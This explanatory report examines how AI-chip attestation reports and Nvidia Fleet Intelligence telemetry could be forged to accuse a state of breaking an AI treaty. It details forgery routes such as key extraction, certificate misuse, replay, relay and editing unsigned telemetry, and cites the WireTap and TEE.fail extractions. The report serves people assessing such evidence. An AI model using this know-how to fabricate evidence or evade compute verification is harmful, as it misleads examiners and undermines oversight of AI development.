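# Forged chip attestations and telemetry as evidence against a state

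## What a signed chip report is and how it could be used to accuse a state

AI chips, the processors companies use to train and run large AI models, can produce digitally signed statements about themselves. The best established kind is the attestation report, which is signed with a secret key held inside the chip. It identifies the chip and the firmware it has loaded, the low-level software that starts and controls the hardware. Data centres also collect telemetry (operating data such as power draw, use and location), which a chip may or may not sign. Manufacturers built these functions so that customers could trust rented machines and manage large fleets of chips. Governments now want to use them to enforce export controls, and researchers have proposed using them to check future international agreements on AI.

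A report that can show compliance can also support an accusation. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above a certain size. One state, the accuser, submits a file of several thousand attestation reports and weeks of telemetry. It says the reports come from chips in an undeclared data centre in another state, the accused state, and that the telemetry shows the heavy, steady load of a large training run. The accused state replies that the site holds no such chips and that the file is fabricated. An examiner, which might be an inspectorate, a panel of experts or a court, has to judge whether the reports are genuine. The examiner's software checks the signatures, and all of them are valid.

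How far that result should move the examiner depends on a few ideas from cryptography.

### Keys, signatures and certificates

A signature scheme uses a pair of matching keys, which are essentially very large numbers. The owner keeps the secret key, *sk*, and gives the public key, *pk*, to anyone who wants it. Signing combines the secret key and a message *m*, which can be any string of bytes, into a short string, *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*). Anyone with the public key can then check the signature by computing Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*), which returns "accept" if *s* was made with the matching secret key on exactly that message, and "reject" otherwise. The scheme is secure if someone who has the public key and many signed messages, but not the secret key, cannot produce a valid signature on a new message with any realistic amount of computing.

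An accuser who holds a genuine report cannot change anything in it, even one digit of the chip's identity, without invalidating the signature. Making a new signature requires the secret key. A competent forger will therefore try to obtain the key or get the chip to sign a false report, rather than try to break the cryptography.

A public key is only a number, so the examiner needs some reason to think it belongs to a real chip. That reason comes from a certificate, a short statement that a given public key belongs to a given device or organisation, signed with the issuer's key. The issuer's key has its own certificate, signed with a key further up the chain, and so on until the chain ends at the manufacturer's root key. No higher key certifies the root key, so the examiner has to obtain its public half beforehand from a source that both states accept.

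Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, uses a chain of five certificates. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of the company's GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work), lists them as the root, model, provisioner, device identity and attestation certificates. Nvidia fuses a unique device key into each GPU's hardware. The GPU then derives its attestation key by mixing a fused secret with measurements of its firmware. The device key signs the certificate for the attestation key, and the attestation key signs the reports. The checker reads the device identity and attestation certificates from the GPU and gets the other three from Nvidia's driver software.

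The "measurements" in such a report come from a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Finding a second file with the same fingerprint is practically impossible, so the fingerprint identifies the file. As a chip starts, it computes fingerprints of its firmware and settings, which go into the report. The checker compares these with the manufacturer's reference values (Nvidia generates its values with each firmware build). If they match, the checker knows which firmware the chip loaded.

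An attestation report doesn't show what the chip went on to calculate. A GPU with approved firmware produces the same measurement whether its owner is training a prohibited model or rendering a film. Servers set up for confidential computing, a mode that shields data even from the machine's operator, provide somewhat more information. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the main processor adds a signed measurement of the virtual machine it launched. That narrows down the software, but it records only what was present at launch. For the accuser in the example, the attestation reports can show that certain chips exist and had certain firmware, but even if genuine, they don't prove a violation. The claim about prohibited training depends on the telemetry and on whatever ties the chips to the site.

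A signed report from last year verifies as well today as it did then. To make sure that a report is new, the party asking for it sends the chip a nonce, a fresh random number that the chip has to include in what it signs. Nobody could have known the number earlier, so the chip must have signed after the request was sent. This convinces the party that chose the nonce, but the examiner has only the accuser's word for when the accuser chose it.

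If a signing key is compromised, the issuer can revoke its certificate by publishing a notice that it should no longer be trusted. A careful checker looks for such notices before accepting anything signed under the certificate. Revocation helps only after someone has noticed the problem. It also casts doubt on genuine reports as well as forged ones, because a report the chip signed the day before a thief copied its key and one the thief signed the day after both carry mathematically valid signatures.

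### What a valid signature proves

The examiner's software follows the chain from the root key to the attestation key, checks for revocations, verifies the signature on each report and compares the measurements with known firmware. If all these checks pass, the examiner can conclude that someone able to use the attestation key signed the reports, and that the manufacturer's chain certifies that key. Every other claim in the accusation needs separate evidence.

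"Someone able to use the key" normally means the chip, but it also includes anyone who has copied the key out of the chip, and their signatures are indistinguishable from the chip's. The signature does not prove when the report was signed, because the timestamp is part of the signed data and whoever controls the signing can choose it. It also does not prove that the contents are true, because a chip can sign a power reading that it did not measure but received from the server around it.

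The most serious gap in a signed chip report, as evidence against a state, is that it doesn't show where the chip is. The device key identifies only the chip. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), a proposal for identifying GPUs without any manufacturer's key, points out that Nvidia's attestation requires trust in the vendor's hierarchy of keys and does not cover the machine's physical location. The accuser has to link the chip to a country using shipping records, intelligence, or measurements of how long the chip's responses take to reach servers at known locations, and a valid signature does not make that evidence any stronger.

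Some of the trouble comes from using attestation for a purpose it wasn't designed for. Ordinarily, a remote party uses it to check a machine before trusting it, as a hospital might before sending patient data to a rented GPU. The hospital requests the report, picks the nonce, gets the answer within moments, and needs to convince only itself. In the treaty case, the examiner didn't request the report. It arrives weeks or months after the event, from a government that wants a particular finding, and the company at the top of the certificate chain may well be subject to that government's laws.

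A valid signature is still useful evidence. A state that had broken the treaty would also claim forgery, and if the mere possibility of a stolen key were enough to dismiss a report, no chip report could ever count against anyone. A valid signature rules out simple fabrications, such as an edited log file or a spreadsheet of invented serial numbers. The remaining fabrications require access to a key, the manufacturer's systems or a working chip, and such access costs money and tends to leave traces. The examiner's job is largely to find out which kind of access a forger would have needed in the case and whether there is any evidence that someone had it.

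How much confidence is enough depends on the purpose. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) argues that a check on exported chips can be worthwhile even if a determined smuggler can beat it, as long as it makes evasion more expensive. That standard is sensible for deterring smugglers, where a positive result leads to an investigation before anyone acts, but it would be a poor one for finding that a government has broken a treaty, because other governments might respond with sanctions or worse.

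### Three routes to a false report

A forger can produce a false report that passes every signature check in three ways. The first is to extract a chip's secret key, which lets the forger sign anything in that chip's name on any computer. The second is to misuse the manufacturer's infrastructure. With the signing keys that issue certificates, the forger could invent chips that no factory ever made. The forger could also misuse the verification service, a server that checks reports and issues signed verdicts on them. The third is to misrepresent when or where a genuine report was made, which requires no stolen key. In a replay, the forger presents an old report as new. In a relay, the forger forwards a request to a real chip elsewhere and presents the response as coming from a machine at the accused site.

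Researchers who study chip verification have mostly worried about the opposite deception, in which a state hides a violation. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that well-resourced states will try to subvert the system this way. They single out the chip's private key as the main security issue for remote location checks, because anyone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be where it is not. The owner of a smuggled chip could use the stolen key to pretend that the chip never moved. An accuser could use the same key to make a chip appear to be in a country it has never entered. A chip that resists its owner's tampering therefore also protects states against false accusations, but Scher and Thiergart wrote that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states.

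A state hiding a violation has to fool the monitoring system on every chip involved for as long as the violation lasts, whereas an accuser inventing one has to produce a single convincing file, once, and can choose the moment and the chips. But the accuser's story also has to be consistent with evidence outside the file. The accused state can open the site, account for its chips and produce its own records, and a fabricated identity may turn out to belong to a GPU that has been running in somebody else's data centre.

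Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the American server maker Super Micro, including an executive, for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the charges, to deceive inspectors, the scheme used non-working replicas of servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, in place of equipment that had already gone to China, and one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection. The alleged deception was physical rather than cryptographic, and its purpose was to hide chips. But only a shipment of servers was at stake, and a government that hoped to bring down a treaty or justify a strike could spend much more.

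A search of research preprints found no case of a forged chip attestation being used against a state. The search did not cover news reports or court records, so it is weak evidence that no such case exists.

### The policy setting in December 2026

Chip reports that an accuser might use as evidence are becoming more common because of export controls, not treaties. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have moved chips there through third countries. The US government has therefore pressed Nvidia to find out where its products end up.

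On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its service for monitoring data-centre chips. The requirement applies to "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI computing. They are to use the service to "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits", according to Nvidia's release as quoted in Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. The service then covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, by Nvidia's count as reported in CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) noted that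 nobody yet knew when the requirement would begin, which generations of chips it would cover or what would happen to a provider that refused.

Nvidia first presented the tool as an opt-in service that customers installed to monitor power use, errors and overheating. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported, citing Bloomberg, that Nvidia later required cloud companies in the region to use it if they wanted official partner status. The scheme was otherwise voluntary at that point, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer that used the software.

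Fleet Intelligence gathers its telemetry through a program on the customer's own servers, and the chip signs only the firmware measurements. The service supports Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but offers attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. An unknown share of the 100,000 GPUs therefore sends Nvidia operating data without any chip signature. If an accuser describes a file only as "Fleet Intelligence data", an examiner cannot tell whether a chip signed any of it.

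Congress may turn this company policy into a legal duty. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The first version, reproduced in AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before export. It also ordered a study of further measures, including "workload verification methods", or ways to check what a chip computes. The House Foreign Affairs Committee announced on 26 March 2026 that it had approved the bill (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). The vote was 42 to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*.

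By then the text had changed. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critique by a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise but quotes the committee's version at length, shows that the deadline had grown to one year and that "periodic on-site audits or inventories" would count as a security mechanism. Commerce could choose those instead of anything built into the chip, so the bill might not produce a flood of signed reports. The committee's version would also require reports to BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden destinations, including cases with evidence of attempts to "disable, spoof, falsify, manipulate, mislead, or circumvent" it. The corresponding list from 2025 does not include "falsify."

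As of early December 2026 the Act is not law, though its chances have improved sharply. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, and that his was the last approval needed from congressional leaders. Her anonymous sources described the changes to the text as minimal. Congress had yet to release or pass the final package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Eastland described the measure as a requirement for "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", which suggests that the text still allows a choice between chip-based checks and stock-taking.

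If the Act passes, an American agency will receive a growing number of reports about chips that may have been diverted. The committee's version would also let Commerce keep a record of the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman wants to make this record compulsory because it could later help to verify a treaty. A record compiled before any dispute would indeed help an examiner test whether a chip named in an accusation was ever near the accused state. But the record would belong to one government, and if that government were also the accuser, the accused state would have good reason to ask for evidence from another source.

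Using chip reports under an international agreement is still only a proposal. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that export checks could be used to test methods that a later AI agreement might need. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a more ambitious scheme, in which secure processors would sit beside AI chips and data centres would keep verifiable records of their work. If the records covered nearly everything a data centre did, its operator could show that no large prohibited run had taken place there. The paper suggests that states might begin with informal checks of this kind and turn them into a formal agreement later. Such records would also give accusers a new kind of evidence, because a gap in a normally complete record looks suspicious whatever its cause.

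Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that most of the methods they surveyed needed years of research before anyone could use them. They thought it would be hard to recognise a training run from external measurements such as power consumption when the operator is trying to mislead. An accuser who can manipulate the telemetry has the easier task of making ordinary work, or no work at all, look like training.

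## Finding which key stands behind each statement in a report

One line of the accuser's file might describe a genuine Nvidia Blackwell GPU with approved firmware, in a data centre in the accused state, that drew close to full power for six weeks while training a prohibited model. That line contains five claims, about the chip's identity, firmware, location, power draw and workload. The examiner first separates them and finds out which key, if any, signed each one. Otherwise, the examiner may treat a valid signature on the firmware as evidence for the location and power readings, which the chip never signed.

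### From the fused secret to the verdict

In Nvidia's scheme, the chain of keys begins with the device key fused into each GPU, and the company has published few details about the rest of the chain. Much of what outsiders know comes from *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a paper by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University. They intercepted the traffic between Nvidia's software and an H100, a Hopper-generation GPU, and compared it with the company's patents. According to the patents, only one small processor inside the GPU, the Secure Processor, can read the device key and produce the attestation report. In a conference talk, attestation was attributed to a different internal processor, and the researchers could not determine which account was correct. They thought it made no difference to security, because both processors are inside the part of the GPU that is trusted under the scheme.

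When the GPU starts, it runs permanent start-up code, which checks and loads the next layer of firmware. The GPU then derives its attestation key as *ak* = *f*(*u*, *h*), where *u* is the fused secret and *h* is the fingerprints of particular firmware components. If any of those components changes, *h* changes, and so does the attestation key. If the operator updated those components between two reports from the same GPU, different attestation keys are therefore expected, and an unchanged key would need explaining.

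The device key certifies the attestation key, so anyone who stole the device key could certify an attestation key made on an ordinary computer.

The checking software follows the certificate chain up to the root. A tampered driver could supply false upper certificates, so the software discards the root certificate it receives and uses its own copy. It also checks with an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain.

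If the chain is valid, the checker requests the report. It contains 64 records, each with the fingerprint of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. A separate block identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS (the GPU's start-up firmware).

The checker uses the version details to fetch the files that list Nvidia's approved values, then compares the fingerprints with those values. Nvidia signs these files under a separate certificate chain with its own root. The statement "This GPU has approved firmware" therefore depends on both the chip's signature on what it loaded and Nvidia's signature on the approved values. Someone who controlled the approved values could add altered firmware to the list, but the GPU loads only firmware that carries a valid Nvidia signature. To get the altered firmware to run, the forger would also need the key that signs firmware or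 a way around the GPU's check.

Customers can leave the comparison to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which fetches the approved values itself, as Nvidia's *Architecture Overview* explains. The service runs in an enclave, a part of a cloud machine shielded from the rest, and issues its verdict as a signed token in a standard format, according to Nvidia's *Introduction* to the service.

The token carries the service's signature, so an examiner who receives only the token has to take Nvidia's word that the evidence existed and passed. With the original report, the examiner can repeat the comparison but still depends partly on Nvidia. For example, Intel's attestation service offers customers a local checker for Nvidia GPUs, but Intel notes that the checker still relies on Nvidia for the approved values and certificate status. The examiner should ask the accuser for the original reports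 and treat a refusal as a weakness in the case.

When someone uses Nvidia's attestation service to get a token, Nvidia collects the IP address and the GPU's unique identity, and deletes this data once it no longer needs it. If the examiner asks early enough, Nvidia may still be able to say when it checked a given GPU and which network address the request came from.

All these details come from a study of a Hopper chip, but Fleet Intelligence offers attestation only on later generations. The researchers saw signs in the driver code that, from Blackwell onwards, the Secure Processor can take over some start-up duties. An examiner would therefore need Nvidia to confirm the exact chain for the generation named in the file.

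### What Fleet Intelligence collects without the chip's signature

Fleet Intelligence uses this chain for its integrity check. Its program on the server, which Nvidia calls the agent, sends the GPU's signed measurements to the verification service daily or on demand. Six weeks of daily checks would yield about 42 signed reports for each GPU. Only the telemetry describes what the GPU was doing between reports.

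The agent collects telemetry differently. According to Nvidia's *Architecture*, it reads the GPU's condition through Nvidia's management software on the server and gets figures for memory, disks and network from the operating system. Nvidia (2026) published the agent's code with a description that lists power, temperature, clock speed and utilisation among the readings. The code has separate packages for attestation and for exporting telemetry. The export package takes its data from a database on the server and sends them to a central address. Neither document mentions a chip signature on any of these readings.

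The server's administrator could therefore change a power reading in the management software, the agent or the database, and no signature check would fail. The administrator could also run a modified copy of the agent. Nvidia published the agent's code so that customers could see what it collects, but an examiner can't tell from the published code which version ran on a particular server.

The system does authenticate the sender. According to Nvidia's *Usage*, a manual page for the agent, the operator obtains an enrolment token from Nvidia's website. The agent exchanges it for a second token, which it stores on the server and uses for later uploads over an encrypted connection. Nvidia can then tell which enrolled customer is sending data. The manual describes no step that ties the token to a particular GPU, so someone who copied it could probably upload invented readings from another machine.

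Enrolment is also fairly permissive. According to Nvidia's *Inventory*, another page of the manual, an operator can reuse an enrolment token until it expires. Before enrolment the agent checks the GPU, the driver and the presence of the attestation tool, but the operator can override a failed check. The agent accepts GPUs as old as the Ampere generation, although it supports attestation only on Blackwell and newer chips, according to Nvidia's *RPM Installation*. A properly enrolled machine can therefore send telemetry without ever having produced a signed report.

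At sites without a network connection, the agent can write its readings to ordinary files on the server. Nvidia does not describe any signature on these files. If an accuser presents such a file, it deserves about as much trust as a spreadsheet, and the examiner has to ask who has had access to it.

Even authenticated data from a GPU may be useless to a third party. In confidential computing mode, the GPU and the virtual machine using it agree on a shared secret, from which they derive keys to protect the traffic between them. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* counts 44 such keys on an H100. The paper describes some of this traffic as "signed", but the signing key is a shared one. The virtual machine can tell that a message came from the GPU because it didn't write the message itself. An examiner given a log of the traffic can't tell which of them wrote a message, because either could have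 produced it with the shared key.

### Where the location comes from

The location in a Fleet Intelligence record can be one that the customer typed in. Customers group their machines into "compute zones", which usually correspond to a site or region. In version 1.1, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, they assigned machines to zones on the website. Since version 1.4.2, the agent has passed on a zone name that the operator sets on the server. The customer can then give the zone a city, country and coordinates with a single command.

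Nvidia's *CLI guide* illustrates the command with a zone in Baltimore but gives coordinates about 27 kilometres south of the city's centre. The guide mentions no check that would catch a zone placed in the wrong city or country, though a slip in a manual doesn't prove that real records are wrong.

The same coordinates appear in a sample inventory record that Nvidia provides for programmers. The location is directly below a field showing that the firmware check passed, so a reader could easily assume both have been verified. The firmware result is based on evidence signed by a chip, but an employee may have typed in the location.

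Nvidia may also have its own location estimate. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, citing Reuters, reported that the software could estimate a chip's position from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers, about as accurately as an IP address would. This estimate would not depend on what the customer typed, but the delay is measured outside the chip, and Nvidia has stated that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology. If a file gives only "location", the examiner has to establish whether it means the customer's entry, an IP address or a timing estimate.

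### Nvidia's signature on a whole inventory

An accuser might present an inventory of thousands of GPUs signed by Nvidia, which looks like much stronger evidence. Fleet Intelligence produces these inventories for audits and regulators. According to Nvidia's *Reports*, the customer downloads a table and a signature that covers the whole table and its creation time. Anyone with Nvidia's public key for the service can check the signature, and a successful check prints "Verified OK".

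Nvidia says its signature means that the service produced exactly this table and that nobody has altered it since. The signature doesn't show that every entry is true, because it also covers any false information from the customer that the table includes, such as a wrong city. The examiner should ask where Nvidia got the values in each column.

The signature does rule out some forgeries, because an invented table, or a real one with added rows, would fail the check. The examiner can also request a fresh copy of the table. Nvidia designed the service to regenerate the same report byte for byte, so the copy should match the accuser's. The request may require the cooperation of the customer, which could be a cloud company in the accused state. Nvidia doesn't enter its report signatures in a public log, so an outsider has no independent list of what the service has signed.

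Nvidia's own records of the underlying telemetry are better evidence than a copy from the accuser. They can show whether Nvidia received a reading at the time or someone added it to the file later, but not whether the reading was true when the agent sent it. According to the Nvidia guide, version 1.1 of the service kept data for 365 days by default, and customers could change that period. The inventory also records when each machine joined the service. If a server enrolled a week before the accusation, telemetry from the previous spring can't have reached Nvidia through that enrolment.

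### The false ship tracks of 2020 and 2021

Some widely used telemetry carries no signatures. For example, ships fitted with the Automatic Identification System (AIS) broadcast their identity number, position, course and speed by radio. Shore stations and satellites pick up the messages, and websites combine them into public maps. Nothing in a message proves who sent it, so anyone who knows a ship's number can produce messages in its name.

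On the night of 18 June 2021, the British destroyer HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate HNLMS Evertsen were docked in the Ukrainian port of Odesa, but false AIS tracks showed them leaving and sailing to within about two nautical miles of the harbour entrance at Sevastopol, the headquarters of Russia's Black Sea Fleet in occupied Crimea. Three days later, the naval analyst H I Sutton reported in USNI News that the tracks were false, citing harbour webcams that had shown both ships at their berths all night.

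Five days after the false voyage, Defender actually sailed through waters off Crimea that Russia claims, and Russia said its forces had fired warning shots. Anyone who wanted to present the ship as a repeat intruder could already point to the false track on a public map.

Bjorn Bergman, an analyst working with the environmental groups SkyTruth and Global Fishing Watch, found that the Black Sea case was one of many. His *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* (2021) describes false positions for around a hundred naval vessels, mostly from European countries. One group of tracks showed the British aircraft carrier HMS Queen Elizabeth and several escorts heading for the Irish Sea in September 2020, but satellite images showed no ships there.

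Bergman noticed that the messages in false tracks of Swedish warships differed slightly from those that real transmitters send, and he searched a worldwide archive for the same differences. The false tracks appeared in data from shore stations but never from satellites, which suggested that someone had fed simulated messages into the data without broadcasting anything at sea. He did not establish who was responsible.

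The forger had used the ships' real identity numbers, so looking them up would have seemed to confirm the story. GPU telemetry could be forged in the same way. A forger with a leaked inventory could attach false power readings to the serial numbers and identifiers of real GPUs. An examiner who then confirmed with Nvidia that the chips were genuine still wouldn't know whether the readings were real.

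Sutton's webcams and Bergman's satellite images were reliable because the forger had no control over them. A GPU is harder to observe than a destroyer. The nearest equivalents for a data centre are electricity bills, the grid operator's records and an inspector's visit, and none of these can show what an individual chip was doing. Bergman's other method, finding flaws in the data, works only until the forger learns to imitate real messages accurately.

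### Signing claims about the computation itself

A signature on the power readings would not authenticate the most important claim, which is what work the chips were doing, because many kinds of work use a lot of power. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware, called flexHEG, that would sign statements about the work itself. Each AI chip, or group of chips, would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a small "guarantee processor" placed between the AI chip and the outside world. This processor could inspect the data and instructions going in and out, and would sign its statements with its own private key. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase that key.

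The guarantee processor would issue a signed "receipt" for each piece of work, recording what data went in, how the chip processed them and how many arithmetic operations it used. The receipt could include fingerprints of the training data. When one chip passed an intermediate result to another, the receipt would go with it. At the end of a training run, the processors could trace the receipts back to the beginning and add up the operations. They could then sign a single statement, for example that training the model took fewer than a certain number of operations, and keep everything else private.

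That final statement carries one signature but depends on every receipt underneath it. Suppose a treaty sets a limit of 10²⁶ operations, and 20,000 chips each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second for 46 days. Each chip contributes about 4 × 10²¹ operations, so the total is about 8 × 10²⁵, which is within the limit. To push the total over the limit, an accuser would have to add more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A single false receipt for that amount would be implausible because it would credit one chip with over 600 years of work. Spreading the false work plausibly over the same 46 days would require the keys of more than 5,000 additional guarantee processors, or control of a key that could certify invented ones. The examiner should therefore ask for the underlying receipts and check that no chip did more than its hardware allows, even though the design is partly meant to keep those receipts private.

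Another question is how the accuser got the receipts. Petrie and colleagues mainly consider an operator who wants to prove something about its own chips and chooses what to share. An accuser holding another state's receipts must have received them under an agreement, bought them, stolen them, or forged them.

How much the signature proves also depends on where the guarantee processor sits. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, favour a design in which it has direct access to the chip's data path, for example by replacing the network controller. It could then check the work without trusting the AI chip's reports about itself. They also consider a device in a spare server slot that reads the GPU's memory, but warn that a sophisticated actor may be able to fake the readings as they pass through other components. The guarantee processor would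 then put a genuine signature on false data.

Software could produce similar records sooner. According to Petrie and Aarne, the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are working on credible records of how a model was trained, using the security hardware in a server's main processors. Building the guarantee processor into AI chips would take longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that once a manufacturer starts active work on chips with integrated flexHEG hardware, those chips would need 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development. So for some years, most files about large training runs will contain no signature from a guarantee processor.

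### The keys side by side

The table lists what a dishonest holder of each key or credential could claim. A landmark would time a chip's answers to work out the farthest away the chip could be. Nvidia's public documents do not specify the scope of its model and provisioner certificates, so the table gives only what follows from their place in the certificate chain.

| Key or credential | Who holds it | False statement it permits | How many chips it covers |
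|---|---|---|---|
| Device key | One GPU, in its fuses | "This attestation key belongs to this GPU", and through that key any report in the GPU's name | One |
| Attestation key | The same GPU, which derives it from a fused secret and its firmware | "This GPU loaded this firmware" | One, until an update changes the firmware used to derive the key |
| Intermediate certificate keys (model and provisioner) | Nvidia | "This device key belongs to a real GPU", for a GPU that no factory made | Every GPU certified under that key, and any number of invented ones |
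| Root key | Nvidia | Any false certificate further down the chain | Every GPU whose chain ends at that root |
| Reference-value key | Nvidia | "This altered firmware is approved" | Every GPU that can be made to load the firmware |
| Verification service key | Nvidia, in a cloud enclave | "This GPU passed", without any evidence from a GPU | Any GPU, real or invented, if the examiner accepts the verdict alone |
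| Fleet Intelligence report key | Nvidia | "The service produced this inventory" | Every GPU listed |
| Host agent's token (not a signing key) | The server's operator | Any reading of power, use or temperature, and any zone name | Every GPU attributed to the enrolled server |
| Landmark key | Whoever runs the landmark | "This chip answered within so many milliseconds" | Every chip that the landmark times |
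| Guarantee processor's key (proposed) | One flexHEG device | "This chip did this much work on these data" | The chip or chips in one enclosure |

The number of chips in the file helps narrow down how someone could have forged it. To fabricate signed reports from 3,000 GPUs with stolen device keys, a forger would have to extract 3,000 keys, each from a different physical chip. By misusing one provisioner key, a forger could certify 3,000 invented GPUs, although Nvidia should have no record of making them. If the GPUs and their reports are genuine and only the telemetry is false, the forger didn't need a chip key. Administrator access to the servers or copies of the agents' tokens would have been enough. If the examiner accepts files that never passed through Nvidia, the forger could have written the false telemetry in a text editor.

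## Checking whether a key was extracted from a chip

A forger who has copied a GPU's device key can sign any statement as that chip, and the forged reports pass every signature check until someone discovers the theft and the manufacturer revokes the certificate. A stolen attestation key is less useful, because a firmware update may replace it.

An attacker with either key can forge reports from only one chip. The manufacturer's certificate ties a stolen key to the chip it came from, so every forged report carries that chip's identity. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) relies on this limit in its proposal for proving which organisation manages a server.

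How much damage one extracted key does depends on what the checker accepts. According to *πCreds* (2026), a proposal for private online credentials, extracting an attestation key "completely invalidates attestation guarantees". That is true of a service that admits any genuine machine, because one stolen key is enough to get in. But an accusation that names 30,000 chips needs 30,000 identities, and the examiner can investigate each of them.

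### Keys taken from server processors in 2025

The published key extractions are from server CPUs. Intel's CPUs offer trusted execution environments (TEEs), protected areas that even the machine's operator should not be able to read. Intel's SGX protects single programs this way, and its newer TDX protects whole virtual machines. Both produce signed reports, much as an Nvidia GPU does.

On 30 September 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed WireTap, an attack that extracted an SGX attestation key. The attack required physical access to the server and second-hand equipment costing less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. It took under 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual. The post describes how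 the researchers used a forged report to join a blockchain's test network and received the secret that its members share.

Four weeks later, an overlapping team, Chuang, Seto and colleagues, announced *TEE.fail*, an attack that worked on newer servers and on TDX as well as SGX. They again spent less than $1,000 on equipment. Earlier research had put the cost at about $170,000, which they considered a vast overestimate. They extracted keys from machines with Intel's highest trust status, "UpToDate", and could then sign any SGX or TDX report they wanted.

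According to the Ritual employee's post, TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes, and one forged report verified as "UpToDate" even though its measurements were nonsensical. A checker that compared the measurements with approved values would have rejected that report, but the forger could just as easily have copied the approved values into it.

The results for other manufacturers' chips were more limited. On AMD processors, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from software running inside a protected virtual machine, but did not report extracting the key the processor uses to sign its own attestation reports. They also passed Nvidia's attestation without needing an Nvidia key, by presenting a report from a GPU in a different computer.

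Intel and AMD replied that their products were never meant to resist this kind of physical attack. After WireTap, Intel said it did not plan to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. Intel's notice about the second attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), names its 4th and 5th generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 as the platforms concerned and does not change that position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company does not plan to provide mitigations.

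Intel has also indicated that it cannot fix the underlying weakness by updating the processor's internal code, according to Chuang and colleagues. Servers already in use will therefore remain vulnerable until their owners replace them. Intel recommends a stronger memory-protection mode on its newer processors, but as a defense against Battering RAM, a separate physical attack that other researchers published in 2025. Having that mode switched on doesn't show that a server would have resisted TEE.fail.

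The manufacturers' position makes sense for customers who rent servers in a guarded data centre and trust the company that runs it. It is less reassuring when the suspected forger is a government with its own servers and laboratories. According to the Ritual employee's post, every blockchain network that published a response to the attacks either already vetted its operators or began to do so, rather than relying on a valid report alone. An examiner should not rely on "UpToDate" alone either, because it describes the processor's security status and does not show who has opened the server.

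### The GPU's own device key

A stolen Intel key can't sign an Nvidia GPU's report. The two keys are in different chips, and their certificates lead to different manufacturers' root keys.

The GPU's device key also appears harder to reach. Sakurai notes that Intel's design holds the attestation key in the server's main memory, where the 2025 attacks took place. Nvidia fuses the device key into the GPU, and the GPU's memory is inside the same package, so an attacker would have to open the package to probe either one. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes this as technically difficult, with a high chance of permanently damaging the silicon. But the same paper places such attacks outside the threat model for Nvidia's confidential computing, so Nvidia does not promise that the design will withstand them.

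Brief searches found no published extraction of an Nvidia GPU's device key. That is weak evidence about what a well-funded state laboratory can do, since a government that had succeeded would have good reason to keep it secret. The examiner can say that extracting the Intel keys is proven and cheap, but that the cost of extracting the GPU key is unknown.

Processor keys still matter in an accusation about GPUs, because the main processor signs the measurement of the virtual machine. A forger with a stolen processor key could combine a genuine GPU report with a false statement that the server started a particular training program. For each claim about software, the examiner should check whether the GPU or the main processor signed it.

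### How many identities a forger needs

The size of the alleged training run determines roughly how many chips the accuser has to name. If the run used *C* operations, each chip delivers *r* useful operations per second and the run lasted *t* seconds, the number of chips is

*N* = *C* / (*r* × *t*).

Suppose the accuser alleges a run of 10²⁶ operations over 90 days, on chips that each deliver 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so each chip contributes about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations, and the run needs about 32,000 chips. Faster chips or a longer run would lower that number, but it would still be in the thousands.

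| Length of the run | Chips needed at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second | Chips needed at 10¹⁵ operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 96,000 | 39,000 |
| 90 days | 32,000 | 13,000 |
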